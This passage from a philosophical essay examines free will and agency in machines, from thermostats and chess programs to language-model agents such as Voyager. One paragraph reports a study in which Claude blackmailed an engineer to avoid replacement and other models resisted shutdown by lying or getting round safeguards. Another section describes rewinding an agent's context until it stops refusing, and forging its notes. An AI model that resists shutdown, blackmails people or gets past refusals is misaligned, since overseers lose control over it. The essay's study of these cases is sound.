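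A better answer is that explanations by beliefs can be useful even to someone who knows everything about the circuits. A complete list of voltages wouldn't show that many other voltages would have encoded the same fence and led to the same route. That fact doesn't depend on what anyone knows. List says that software engineers need higher-level descriptions even though they built the machine. But this answer isn't enough for his argument, because the thermostat's state "too cold" also satisfies both counterfactuals. Many slightly different positions of its metal strip would turn on the heating, and without that state the heating would stay off. If the thermostat lacks free will, it must be because its beliefs explain nothing that its switch doesn't, which again raises the question of how much better an explanation has to be.

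### McCarthy's chess program with free will

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, agrees that free will is possible in a deterministic machine but reaches the opposite verdict on chess programs. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, counts an entity as having a limited form of free will if it works out what its possible actions would lead to and then takes the action with the result it prefers. He writes the choice between two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in a situation $s$ roughly like this:

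$$\text{Choose}(a_1, a_2, s) = \begin{cases} a_1 & \text{if the actor prefers } \text{Result}(a_1, s) \text{ to } \text{Result}(a_2, s) \\ a_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

His example is "greedy John", who always prefers to be richer. One action would leave him with $2 million and the other with $1 million. The part of the theory that describes these results is nondeterministic, because it doesn't specify which action John will take. Adding the rule that he chooses whichever action leaves him richer makes the whole theory deterministic, so John takes the $2 million.

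List locates a machine's alternatives in an observer's description of it, while McCarthy locates them in the model the machine uses to compare actions. In the first robot example, the robot needs only to represent the road as an option and work out what would happen if it took it. It doesn't need to be able to take the road from exactly the same micro-state. McCarthy's condition is therefore easier to check, but meeting it doesn't give the robot the categorical ability to do otherwise. McCarthy says readers who object on philosophical grounds to calling this real free will may call it imitation free will.

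The thermostat fails because it reacts directly to the temperature without considering the consequences of heating or not heating. McCarthy thinks almost all animal behaviour fails for the same reason. A frog that flicks out its tongue at a fly doesn't compare catching the fly with letting it go. Practice can remove this kind of free will from a human action by replacing deliberation with an automatic response.

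Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a table listing a move for each one could replace a program that compares moves. The table would play identically but have no free will in McCarthy's sense. The computer scientist Ken Thompson built such tables for chess endgames with five or fewer pieces. A table for the whole game is infeasible, so McCarthy conjectures that any successful chess program must have at least this simple form of free will.

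If the table and the program behave identically, an observer can't tell them apart by watching them play. For animals, McCarthy suggests an experiment that would give indirect evidence. An ape moves a lever that knocks a prize off a shelf to the left or right. The prize then bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. Each baffle can be set to send the prize one way or the other, so there are $2^6 = 64$ possible arrangements. If the ape practised on 32 of them and then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, it would probably be predicting the bounces and not relying on a memorised list. It might still have found a simpler rule, so the experiment would have to rule out obvious shortcuts.

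McCarthy's standard is very low, since a program for greedy John needs only a few lines. He accepts this and rejects Dennett's view that free will requires complexity. McCarthy (2000) had already written that free will is not all-or-nothing and that engineers will have to design it into useful robots. He says that praise and blame need further conditions. List also separates free will from moral responsibility, which he thinks requires a capacity for moral thought. The two therefore disagree about the chess program mainly because McCarthy looks at how it finds its moves, while List compares ways of explaining those moves.

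### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison between explanations into a calculation. They compare two hypotheses about a system's behaviour. A *device* follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an *agent* acts to achieve some goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. If both are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

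They tried this on a triangle moving through a small simulated maze with four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle would react only to its last move and what was directly in front of it. As an agent, it would head for one of the balloons. The researchers calculated how improbable each movement was under each hypothesis, expressed as $-\ln P$, so a lower number means a better explanation:

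| Movement | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent hypothesis about 940 ($e^{6.85}$) times as probable as the device hypothesis, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 99.9%. Neither hypothesis explains the random movement well, but the device hypothesis is more probable, at 92%. Random movement therefore doesn't count as evidence that the triangle is an agent, which fits List's view.

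The result still depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. In another run, the triangle first seemed to head for the magenta balloon and then went to the green one. The device hypothesis scored 64.5, better than the 92.1 for an agent with a single fixed goal, so the triangle looked like a device. When the researchers allowed the agent to change goals, its score fell to 30.3, and the triangle looked like an agent instead. An experimenter also supplied the triangle's moves, so the 99.9% can only mean that it moved like something pursuing a goal, not that it had a goal of its own.

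Orseau and colleagues agree with Dennett that a thermostat is on the "knife edge", because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. They are more willing than List to treat game-playing programs as agents. The go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while the goal of winning is easy to state. The network might therefore pass their test, although it would fail McCarthy's.

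But a mechanical description can be shorter than this suggests. If any computer program counts as a mechanical description, the description can include a general-purpose planner and the goal of winning. It is then longer than the description as an agent by at most a fixed amount, however complicated the behaviour is. List's claim that we could redescribe the chess program mechanically relies on the same possibility. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. This would put such a redescription at a disadvantage, but the observer would again choose the penalty.

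They tested the method only in small grid worlds. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out this limit and tries a related approach in more complex environments. The triangle experiment shows that the calculation can be done, but it is not a finished test for machines with unknown goals.

### Acting differently in a different world

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may look as though it is trying to stop the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

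Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.30. The experimenter now changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. A mouse that is after the cheese will switch to going left and again get it 70% of the time. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would have done just as well at first, but would now succeed only 30% of the time. Making the ice more slippery would also distinguish the two mice. If they ended up on their chosen side only 25% of the time, the mouse that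 is after the cheese should choose the side where the cheese is less likely to be.

By this standard, the thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room and make the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error and then stop learning. The training process would have produced different behaviour in a different world, but the finished system will not adapt. They think this shows how simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever creates them. The agent may therefore not be the machine that the investigator set out to examine.

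The definition can distinguish the two tic-tac-toe programs that McCarthy describes. If a programmer changes the rules so that three in a row loses, the program that compares the results of its moves will play differently once it has the new rules, but the program that looks up its moves in a table will keep making the same ones. An intervention can therefore reveal a structural difference that no record of ordinary games would show. Kenton and colleagues offer a criterion for agency, not free will, but the same intervention would help establish whether a machine's representation of the rules controls its moves in List's sense.

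However, someone has to give the program the new rules, probably by editing a file. The program has adapted if the file counts as information for it, but if the file is part of the program, the programmer has replaced one program with another.

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement of agency can avoid choices like this. They start from the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues but split it into four properties, each of which depends on a decision by the observer:

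- *Boundary.* A person using a stick could be one system with the stick or a separate system that holds it.
- *Source of action.* Whether an action starts in the system depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Abel and colleagues quote Kenton and colleagues as accepting this about their own method.
- *Goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.
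- *Adaptivity.* A machine with a fixed rule adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

They call a set of these decisions a reference frame and say the choice of frame is arbitrary. If they are right, the question "Is the thermostat an agent?" has no answer until someone specifies a frame.

Agency can depend on a frame and still be real. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and both are facts. But physicists have exact rules for converting speeds from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues don't yet have such rules for agency, and they say they have neither a precise definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim.

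The choice of frame may also be less arbitrary than they suggest. They mention, following Dennett, that observers might select frames by their power to predict or explain, and List's test would then be a way of choosing one. That helps with the rock, because assuming it has a goal adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity, but it helps less with the thermostat, for which the mechanical and intentional explanations are about equally good. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that a bacterium needs food whoever is watching. Some goals would then be independent of the observer, but only in systems that have to keep themselves going, and neither the thermostat nor the chess program does.

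Investigators can also agree on a frame before they begin. Two engineers who know every detail of a thermostat's wiring may disagree about whether it is an agent because only one includes its designers in the frame. If they both leave the designers out and connect the thermostat to a cooler, they will both see it fail to adapt.

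## Language-model agents: goals, memory and dependence on prompts

Deciding what counts as part of the system is harder for a language-model agent than for a thermostat. The agent consists of a language model, which calculates how text is likely to continue, and an ordinary program that feeds text to the model and acts on its output. The program lets the agent look things up, send messages or play a computer game. It also keeps the record of what has happened so far, so the model alone has very different properties from the model and program together.

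### How the agent runs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. They then usually use rewards to make its answers more helpful. After that the weights stay fixed, so models typically don't learn after deployment (HKU Bulletin, *Does AI Have a Mind?*).

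What changes while the agent works is its context, the text on which the model bases its next prediction. Suppose the delivery company puts a language-model agent in charge of choosing the robot's route. The program begins with a context that contains general instructions, the address and a list of tools, such as a map and a weather service. It then runs a loop:

1. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the program picks one.
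2. The program adds this token to the context and returns to step 1 until the message is complete.
3. If the message asks for a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and returns to step 1.
4. If the message announces that the job is finished, the loop stops. Any notes the agent has saved can go into the context on another day.

In the simple model of a machine with an internal state, the context and notes make up $s$, while new messages and tool results are the inputs $x$. The weights are part of the rules $f$ and $g$.

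The model first gives each possible token $i$ a score $z_i$. The program turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose the next token must be "park", "road" or "wait", and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of "park" is 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. Other temperatures give different probabilities for the same scores:

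| Temperature | Park | Road | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$, but by convention a temperature of zero means the program always picks the token with the highest score.

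At any other temperature, the program samples by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and choosing the option whose range contains it. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.665 gives "park", a number from 0.665 to 0.910 gives "road", and anything higher gives "wait". A draw of 0.70 therefore sends the robot along the road, but at a temperature of 0.5 the same draw would send it through the park.

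The draw has lasting effects because the chosen token becomes part of the context. Once the agent has written that it will take the road, the model calculates every later token from a context that includes that statement.

### The same prompt twice

The random numbers normally come from a pseudo-random generator. Starting the generator from the same value, called the seed, produces the same series of draws, so in principle the agent will repeat its answers at any temperature. At a temperature of zero there are no draws, and one would expect identical answers every time.

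In practice, a language model often gives different answers when the same run is repeated. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, investigated this in September 2025. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2026 page by Morph, which sells code-editing software, 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs.

Part of the explanation is that computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of additions can matter. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of the research on an OpenAI forum, gives this example:

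$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, the computer loses the 0.1 when it adds it to a much larger number. Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), explains that the order of the additions varies because the load on the server varies. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the processor carries out the additions, which changes the scores very slightly. Thinking Machines found that this matters more than the commonly believed cause, which was that a graphics processor does many calculations in parallel and some happen to finish before others.

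A tiny change is enough to alter which token is chosen if two tokens are almost tied for the highest score. The two runs then have different contexts and may diverge further, much like two logistic-map series that start close together.

The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the result, after which all runs matched. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely available program for running language models, adopted this method. Users can also set a seed for each request, which makes the answer repeatable at temperatures above zero. The method slows SGLang by about 34% on average, compared with the 61.5% slowdown that Thinking Machines had reported for its own version.

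The variation at temperature zero therefore comes from an input that the user can't see (how many other people are using the same server), and is not chance in any deep sense. Hadley's automaton with the nanosecond clock depended on a hidden input in much the same way.

Unpredictability is an especially poor criterion for language-model agents because an operator can change it without changing what the agent has learned or what its goals are. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2, for example, can cut the probability of the most likely token from 0.867 to 0.506. If unpredictability gave the agent free will, its freedom would depend on a setting and on how busy the server was. Krausová and Hazan wanted to give artificial intelligence a quantum random number generator so that it could depart from its own logic. Language models already use a random number generator for nearly every token, though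 generally not a quantum one.

Differently worded answers can also recommend the same action. Eighty answers to a question about the robot's route might all recommend the park. To measure how much the agent's behavior varies, an investigator would have to compare its actions and keep the tool results constant, since a weather service may give a new forecast on the second run. With recorded tool results, the same random seed and repeatable software, a second copy of the agent would predict the first perfectly.

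The luck objection applies here as it did to Briegel's agent. If an engineer restarted the agent a thousand times from the context just before the choice of route, at a temperature of 1 and with fresh random numbers, it would choose the park about 665 times, and nothing in the context would explain why it chose the park in those runs and not in the others.

### What remains after a conversation

A language model on its own has almost no internal state. On each call, it calculates probabilities from the text it receives, and a later call depends on an earlier one only if the surrounding program sends the earlier text again. Programs often store intermediate results to save time, but they could recalculate them from the text. In this respect, the model is a purely reactive machine with an unusually long input.

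The agent as a whole has memory, because the program keeps the context and the notes. Whether a language model "has memory" therefore depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. List says that free will would belong to the whole AI system and not to the device that runs it, so a smartphone wouldn't acquire free will by running an app. This suggests drawing the boundary around the model, program, context and notes together. One set of weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, so on this view, if any of them involved a free agent, each might involve a different one.

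In *The Emergent Mind*, Gaurav Suri and the cognitive scientist Jay McClelland illustrate how briefly a context lasts. Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026), an article promoting a public discussion with Suri, describes their example. If a user says that Jane's sister Mary has a new baby called Allen, a chatbot can work out who Allen's aunt is. The chatbot keeps no record of the sentence after the conversation ends, whereas a person would usually remember it after hearing it once. Newer systems save conversations in an external store and retrieve them when needed. Suri says it is unclear whether such a system answers by reasoning or by retrieving the answer.

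The article compares this store to an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto, who has lost much of his memory, writes new information in a notebook and checks it for a museum's address before he sets out. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, an agent's files might be part of the agent. The notebook at least plays the role that memory plays in other people, since it guides what Otto does and he keeps it up to date himself. An agent can also update its own files and be guided by them.

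Briegel would ask whether the notes merely delay the influence of earlier inputs. A file that only stored old messages would do just that, however large it was. The dispatching agent's notes are more selective. If it writes "the park gate is locked after six", it has taken one useful fact from a long exchange and put it in a form that can affect a later choice. The note still results from the weights, the inputs and the random draws. It makes the agent more flexible, but a deterministic agent could gain the same flexibility.

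An agent can come closer to Briegel's design by writing out several plans before it acts. Sampling makes the plans vary, and the agent can compare them and carry out the best one. Chance then affects which plans the agent considers and is less likely to disrupt the action. Briegel would still object to sampling with a pseudo-random generator.

### Copying, rewinding and editing an agent

Because the agent's changing state is stored as data, an operator could copy its context and notes and run two agents where there had been one, which nobody can do with a human being. If both copies received the same seed and the same tool results, they would act alike. Otherwise their behavior would diverge, though both would have the same record of what happened before the split. Both could satisfy an account of free will based only on how an agent makes its present choices. Responsibility is more complicated,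 because one copy might have a record of planning something that only the other went on to do.

Rewinding affects how much control the agent has. Suppose an operator asks the dispatching agent to send the robot down a closed road, and the agent refuses nine times out of ten. The operator can restore the context after each refusal and ask again. The probability that the agent agrees at least once in 22 attempts is

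$$1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$$

The agent can't become suspicious or irritated, because the restored context contains no trace of the earlier requests. Each refusal may have come from the agent's instructions and its assessment of the road, but together the refusals did very little to keep the robot off the road.

If the agent were repeatable and the operator didn't change the seed, asking the same question again would achieve nothing. The operator would have to change the wording, and might never find a version that worked. Randomness makes a cockroach harder to exploit, but it makes the agent easier to exploit, because an adversary can keep trying until it gets the result it wants and discard the rest.

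Editing raises the problem of manipulation. An operator could write in the notes that the agent has already decided to take the closed road and has checked that it is safe. If the agent acts on this, the decision looks like its own even though somebody else made it. The operator has much the same power as the outsider who controls Blum and Blum's robot through a processor whose messages always win.

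People can also be misled by altered records. If somebody forged an address in Otto's notebook, he would go to the wrong place, but we would say he had been deceived, not that he lacked free will. The comparison works best if the agent can check a forged line in its memory against a map or another note. An agent with no other source to check is in a worse position, particularly if the operator can also change the map.

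An operator's ability to edit an agent's notes doesn't by itself show that the agent's choices belong to the operator. In Frankfurt's example, the device in Jones's brain could have intervened but never did, and his vote still seemed to be his own. To find out where a particular choice came from, an investigator would need a reliable log of who wrote each part of the context and whether anyone had restored an earlier version.

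### Voyager and the imaginary drone

Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, argued in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2025 that some language-model agents already have free will. He combined Dennett's intentional stance with List's three conditions and applied them to the agent Voyager and a fictional assassin drone, Spitenik. Martela says in Aalto University's press release about the article, *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, that both seem to meet all three conditions.

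In 2023, researchers built Voyager, a system that uses the language model GPT-4 to play *Minecraft*, a game in which players explore a world, collect materials and make tools. They gave it the general aim of discovering as many different things as possible, but no list of tasks. GPT-4 received a description of Voyager's surroundings and possessions and proposed a suitable next task. It then wrote a short program to carry out the task, and revised the program if the game returned an error or the attempt failed. Voyager saved the programs that worked and reused them in later, more difficult tasks, so it became more capable although GPT-4's weights never changed.

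Spitenik, by contrast, is a drone that exists only in Martela's article. Martela gives it the cognitive functions of present-day unmanned aircraft. The example can illustrate what the conditions mean, but it can't be evidence that any existing machine meets them.

Martela's claim is about what he calls functional free will, which an entity has if we need to assume it has free will to understand and predict its behaviour. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, distinguishes this from physical free will, in which an agent's intentions would alter chains of physical causes. Martela doesn't claim that the agents have physical free will or are conscious.

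According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he understands the conditions much as List does. An agent has alternatives if internal mechanisms, such as deliberation and foresight, give it several options, and it has control if its own states or intentions, rather than chance or outside coercion, cause its actions.

Voyager fits this description quite well. If it writes that it will make a stone pickaxe and then collects stone and wood, the task explains why it collects them. It could have proposed a different task while holding the same items. To test whether the task controls its behavior, an engineer could replace "make a stone pickaxe" with "catch a fish" before the model writes its program. If Voyager then goes to the water, the proposed task affects what it does, but this doesn't settle whether an agent's stated reasons produce its choices.

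A critic could argue that a language model fails the first condition because it has no beliefs. List discusses two reasons for this objection: the model may give inconsistent answers to different users, and it may be only a "stochastic parrot", Emily Bender and colleagues' phrase for a system that puts together statistically likely text. HKU Bulletin raises a similar doubt, on the grounds that AI isn't coherent in the way a believer is and can't change its mind.

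List replies by citing the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that beliefs might help a model to predict text. A system trained only to predict could then develop beliefs as a by-product, just as people form accurate beliefs because these are useful for playing board games, investing and travelling. List also cites a 2023 experiment in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found individual units in language models that reliably encoded where places are and when events happened, even when the prompt was reworded. The experiment supports the idea that models represent parts of the world, but List counts a representation as a belief only if it also guides action.

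Voyager helps somewhat here because its mistakes can cause failures in the game. If it writes a program that depends on finding iron where there is none, the program will fail, and Voyager can revise it. Voyager's record of its inventory guides what it does next and changes when the inventory changes, which is much of what List requires of a belief. A chatbot that only answers questions may never have its answers tested in this way.

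Martela's second claim is harder to accept. He says that postulating goals, alternatives and intentions is the "only viable" way to explain what his two agents do. This is close to the demanding standard of indispensability that List used in 2024 and later dropped. An engineer could explain Voyager's search for stone by saying that the program prompted the model for a task, the model returned some text, and the program sent that text back with a request for code. This mechanistic explanation is usable, but it leaves out why the task would require stone. Once the engineer adds that, the explanation refers to something very like a goal.

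The argument therefore shows that intentional explanations of Voyager are useful, and probably that they are better than mechanical ones for most purposes, but not that they are the only explanations that could work. Functional free will is defined by what we need to assume to explain behaviour, so an incompatibilist can accept the whole argument and still deny that Voyager could have done otherwise in the sense they think free will requires.

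Martela also says that his conclusions apply broadly to current language-model agents, and that moral responsibility may move from developers to the agents. He adds, like List, that free will is not sufficient for moral responsibility. His suggestion that responsibility may move away from developers is still puzzling, because he also says that developers pass on their own moral convictions to AI by instructing it how to behave. If he is right, they have shaped the standards by which the agent chooses, which is a reason to keep holding them responsible for what it does.

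### Acting only when prompted

Voyager chose its own tasks, but people started it and told it to explore. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we shouldn't regard machines that people start and direct as acting on their own. He describes collaborations in which humans "initiate, supervise, and manage the agency of their robotic collaborators" (quoted by List). A self-driving car needs someone to give it a destination, and many language models produce text only in response to a prompt.

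List answers that a system can have free will while it is making choices, even if it is inactive the rest of the time. He compares it to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant. He also imagines a military drone that has the long-term task of watching a coastline and must evaluate threats nobody defined in advance, and robotic pets that act spontaneously to keep their owners company. He thinks the capacity to take the initiative is a matter of degree and depends on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are.

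Waiting for a prompt can't be what deprives a language-model agent of free will. A programmer could remove the need for a human prompt in a few minutes by connecting the agent to a timer that restarts it every hour. The agent would then act without being asked, but its goals would be exactly the same. Similarly, an employee who does nothing until a customer comes in may still choose freely how to serve the customer.

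The comparison with a hibernating animal is less convincing if the question is whose goals the agent pursues. A bear that wakes up hungry looks for food for itself, whereas the coastal drone, when it detects a ship, continues a task that somebody gave it. List's reply shows that a machine's agency can be interrupted, but Nyholm can still say that the humans and the machine act together, because the humans decided what the machine was for.

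The strength of Nyholm's position depends on how closely people supervise the agent. Nobody approved Voyager's tasks individually. Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (2026) describes AI agents that did things in 2026 that nobody had instructed them to do. It would be strange to call an action a collaboration if the human partner neither knew about it nor would have allowed it. But exceeding a task doesn't prove that an agent has a goal of its own. Like a courier who runs a red light to deliver a customer's parcel, the agent may break a rule to achieve the goal somebody gave it.

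### Borrowed goals

According to Science and Culture Today, Suri and McClelland write that today's AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own". The goals that organise their behaviour belong largely to the designers, who choose the training data and the rewards. People have brain systems that let a goal shape their planning and reasoning for a decade or more. Suri thinks engineers could eventually build something similar into AI.

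In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, a post announcing a new paper, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But he holds that these purposes are currently imposed from outside, whereas organisms have purposes of their own. He doesn't think a system must be biological to have its own purposes, and he sees "tiny hints" that AI could develop in that direction.

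On this view, it makes little difference that Voyager set its own tasks. A pickaxe was useful to it only for exploring further, and it explored because the researchers had told it to. An agent can choose every sub-goal in a long series without the final goal being its own. If the researchers had asked Voyager to build houses instead, it would have proposed different tasks and had no reason to regret not exploring.

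Some evidence suggests that language-model agents can have goals that don't come directly from a prompt. HKU Bulletin reports a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude a fictional scenario where it could either accept being replaced or blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. Claude chose blackmail. Anthropic then tested 16 major models and reported that many resisted being shut down, for example by lying or getting round safeguards.

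The model's resistance to replacement looks like an attempt to go on existing, the goal that Barandiaran and colleagues attribute to simple organisms. But the model may have resisted because it couldn't complete its assigned task after being replaced, or because it was continuing the scenario in the way that similar stories usually go. Researchers could help to separate these explanations by, for example, assuring the model that its replacement would finish the task. If it still resisted, the assigned task would be a less likely explanation, though the model might still be imitating stories.

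The argument about borrowed goals also risks ruling out human agency and free will, because people don't invent their basic goals either. Hunger and fear come from natural selection, and many of the ambitions we later regard as ours come from parents and teachers. A carpenter who fits a kitchen to a customer's design is working towards somebody else's goal but is still acting freely. List's definition requires an agent to have goals and act on them, but doesn't specify where the goals must come from.

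One possible difference between our hunger and an agent's goal is that natural selection has no intentions, while a company wants its agent to deliver parcels. But if an accident produced a computer with the same program, weights and context as the company's agent, it would choose the same routes for the same reasons, even though nobody had imposed a goal on it. Anyone who thinks the accidental agent is freer must explain why history matters when the two agents now work identically. Compatibilists disagree about the same issue in Mele's story about Diana and Ernie.

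What happens after an agent acquires a goal seems more important. A woman whose parents pushed her into medicine may come to care about her patients, or she may find that she hates hospitals and become a gardener. In both cases she compared the goal with other things that matter to her, and her parents can't simply replace it with another. The carpenter can also turn down a customer. But the dispatching agent's operator can replace "deliver quickly" with "save electricity" by editing one line of the instructions, and the agent will pursue the new goal without conflict with the old one.

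Goals and limits that come from training are harder to change than those set in a prompt. A model may refuse a request because of tendencies in its weights, whatever the operator has written in the context. These tendencies resemble an upbringing more than an order, and they could give the agent some independence from its user, though less from the developer, who can retrain the model. The agent can't revise its own weights, so it can reconsider a goal only in its context and notes.

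That would still leave room for a limited kind of self-direction. Suppose the dispatching agent had agreed to use the park whenever possible, recorded over several weeks that the robot was frightening children there, and then proposed giving up the route even though it was the fastest. It would have used what it learned to question one goal in light of another. If both goals came from its instructions, Shea could reasonably say that it was only balancing the company's purposes. The case for a goal of its own would be stronger if nobody had mentioned the children and the agent held to its concern after the company told it to ignore them. Even then, the company could delete the agent's notes.

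## Verschure's six capacities and tests that intervene on the mechanism

Even if the dispatching agent's notes express concern for the children in the park, the company doesn't know whether that concern affected the route. In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (2026), the neuroscientist Paul Verschure wants to answer such questions by altering the mechanism behind a decision and seeing what changes. He accepts determinism and replaces the concept of free will with Responsible Autonomy, a set of six capacities for controlling one's own behaviour, which an agent can have to different degrees. A companion article, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (2026), expresses the capacities as equations and proposes tests for them.

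### Six capacities and a lost wallet

The Brighter Side's *Free will is not an illusion*, a news report on the two articles, explains the capacities with the example of someone who is late for work and finds a wallet on the pavement. With a few details added, the example runs as follows:

- *Active decoupling.* The agent's inner processes can run separately from what is happening around it, so it can simulate things that aren't there. The finder pictures the owner discovering the loss, although the owner is nowhere in sight.
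- *Endogenous drive.* The agent's goals arise from its own needs, not from a reward that somebody else supplies. The finder needs to get to work on time.
- *Leeway.* The agent generates several possible actions from its own model of the world and its own history. The finder could look for identification, take the wallet to a nearby shop or leave it where it is.
- *Normative self-governance.* The agent infers other people's norms and can hold back an impulse because of them. Respect for other people's property counts against pocketing the cash.
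- *Diachronic integrity.* The agent keeps to its goals over time in spite of distractions. The finder decides to return the wallet after work and still does so when a friend suggests a drink.
- *Experiential ownership.* The agent attributes its actions and their results to itself, as opposed to other people or mere physics. The finder registers returning the wallet as her own act, which she wouldn't do if it had fallen out of her bag in front of its owner.

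Diachronic integrity is the capacity that depends most directly on memory, since the finder can't act in the evening on a decision she has forgotten. Leeway also needs memory, because in Verschure's model an agent builds its options by recombining stored fragments of experience. Active decoupling and leeway both make behaviour independent of the current input. Endogenous drive requires goals of one's own, which Verschure ties to self-maintenance because a need is a departure from a condition the agent must preserve to stay viable. But he is less strict than Farnsworth about what self-maintenance involves, since a system with purely informational sensors and effectors could qualify if the need it regulates is really its own.

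Verschure concludes that no current AI system comes close to meeting his criteria. People supply these systems' objectives and control the training that gives them their norms. He doesn't count the randomness in a language model's word choice as leeway, because it draws on statistics that people supplied and adds only luck. Briegel wanted real chance in an agent's memory, whereas Verschure wants a deterministic search that reaches different options because of the agent's own history.

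### From an option to an act

In the model, the agent compresses its present situation into a few remembered fragments, expands these into possible courses of events, selects one and releases it as an action if it passes three checks. The first two concern whether the plan is coherent and whether the agent's predictions about such plans have been reliable. The third compares the pull towards the plan, $A^+$, with the pull away from it, $A^-$, both between 0 and 1. The agent commits itself only if

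$$|A^+ - A^-| \geq \theta_0 + \eta \cdot \min(A^+, A^-)$$

where $\theta_0$ is a basic threshold and $\eta$ sets how much inner conflict raises it. Suppose $\theta_0 = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.5$. If the pull towards returning the wallet is 0.7 and the pull away is 0.1, the difference is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.25, so the finder acts. If being late raises the pull away to 0.5, the difference falls to 0.2 and the threshold rises to 0.45, so she goes on deliberating.

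An investigator can alter $\eta$ in the equation. Raising it should make the finder hesitate longer over plans that both attract and repel her, but should hardly affect plans that involve no conflict. If she slowed down on every plan, that would suggest the change had merely impaired her.

### A filter and a process that weighs the rule

The Brighter Side illustrates the need for such interventions with a system that consistently follows a rule. The cause might be a filter that blocks forbidden outputs, or the system might weigh the rule against other priorities while choosing.

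Suppose two delivery robots have the rule of avoiding the park when school ends. The first plans the fastest route, and a final check replaces "park" with "road" at that time of day. The second treats the crowd of children as equivalent to six extra minutes and picks the route with the lower total. The park normally saves four minutes, so both robots take the road every afternoon. An engineer can still tell them apart:

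| What the engineer does | Robot with the filter | Robot that weighs the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Road | Road |
| Reads the plan before any final check | Park | Road |
| Makes the park appear to save eight minutes | Road | Park |
| Cuts the penalty from six minutes to three | No penalty to cut | Park |
| Removes the rule | Park | Park |

Removing the rule shows that it mattered in both robots but not how it worked. The other interventions show where the rule entered the decision and whether anything could outweigh it. An outsider could carry out one of these interventions by sending a false traffic report. But if the second robot's penalty were 60 minutes, no believable report would outweigh it. Neither robot would enter the park, and only someone with access to the penalty could tell them apart.

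For normative self-governance, Verschure requires an agent to represent a norm as a reason, be able to revise it, and weigh it against its own needs. The robot weighs a rule, but that isn't enough, because a programmer chose the six minutes and the robot can't reconsider them.

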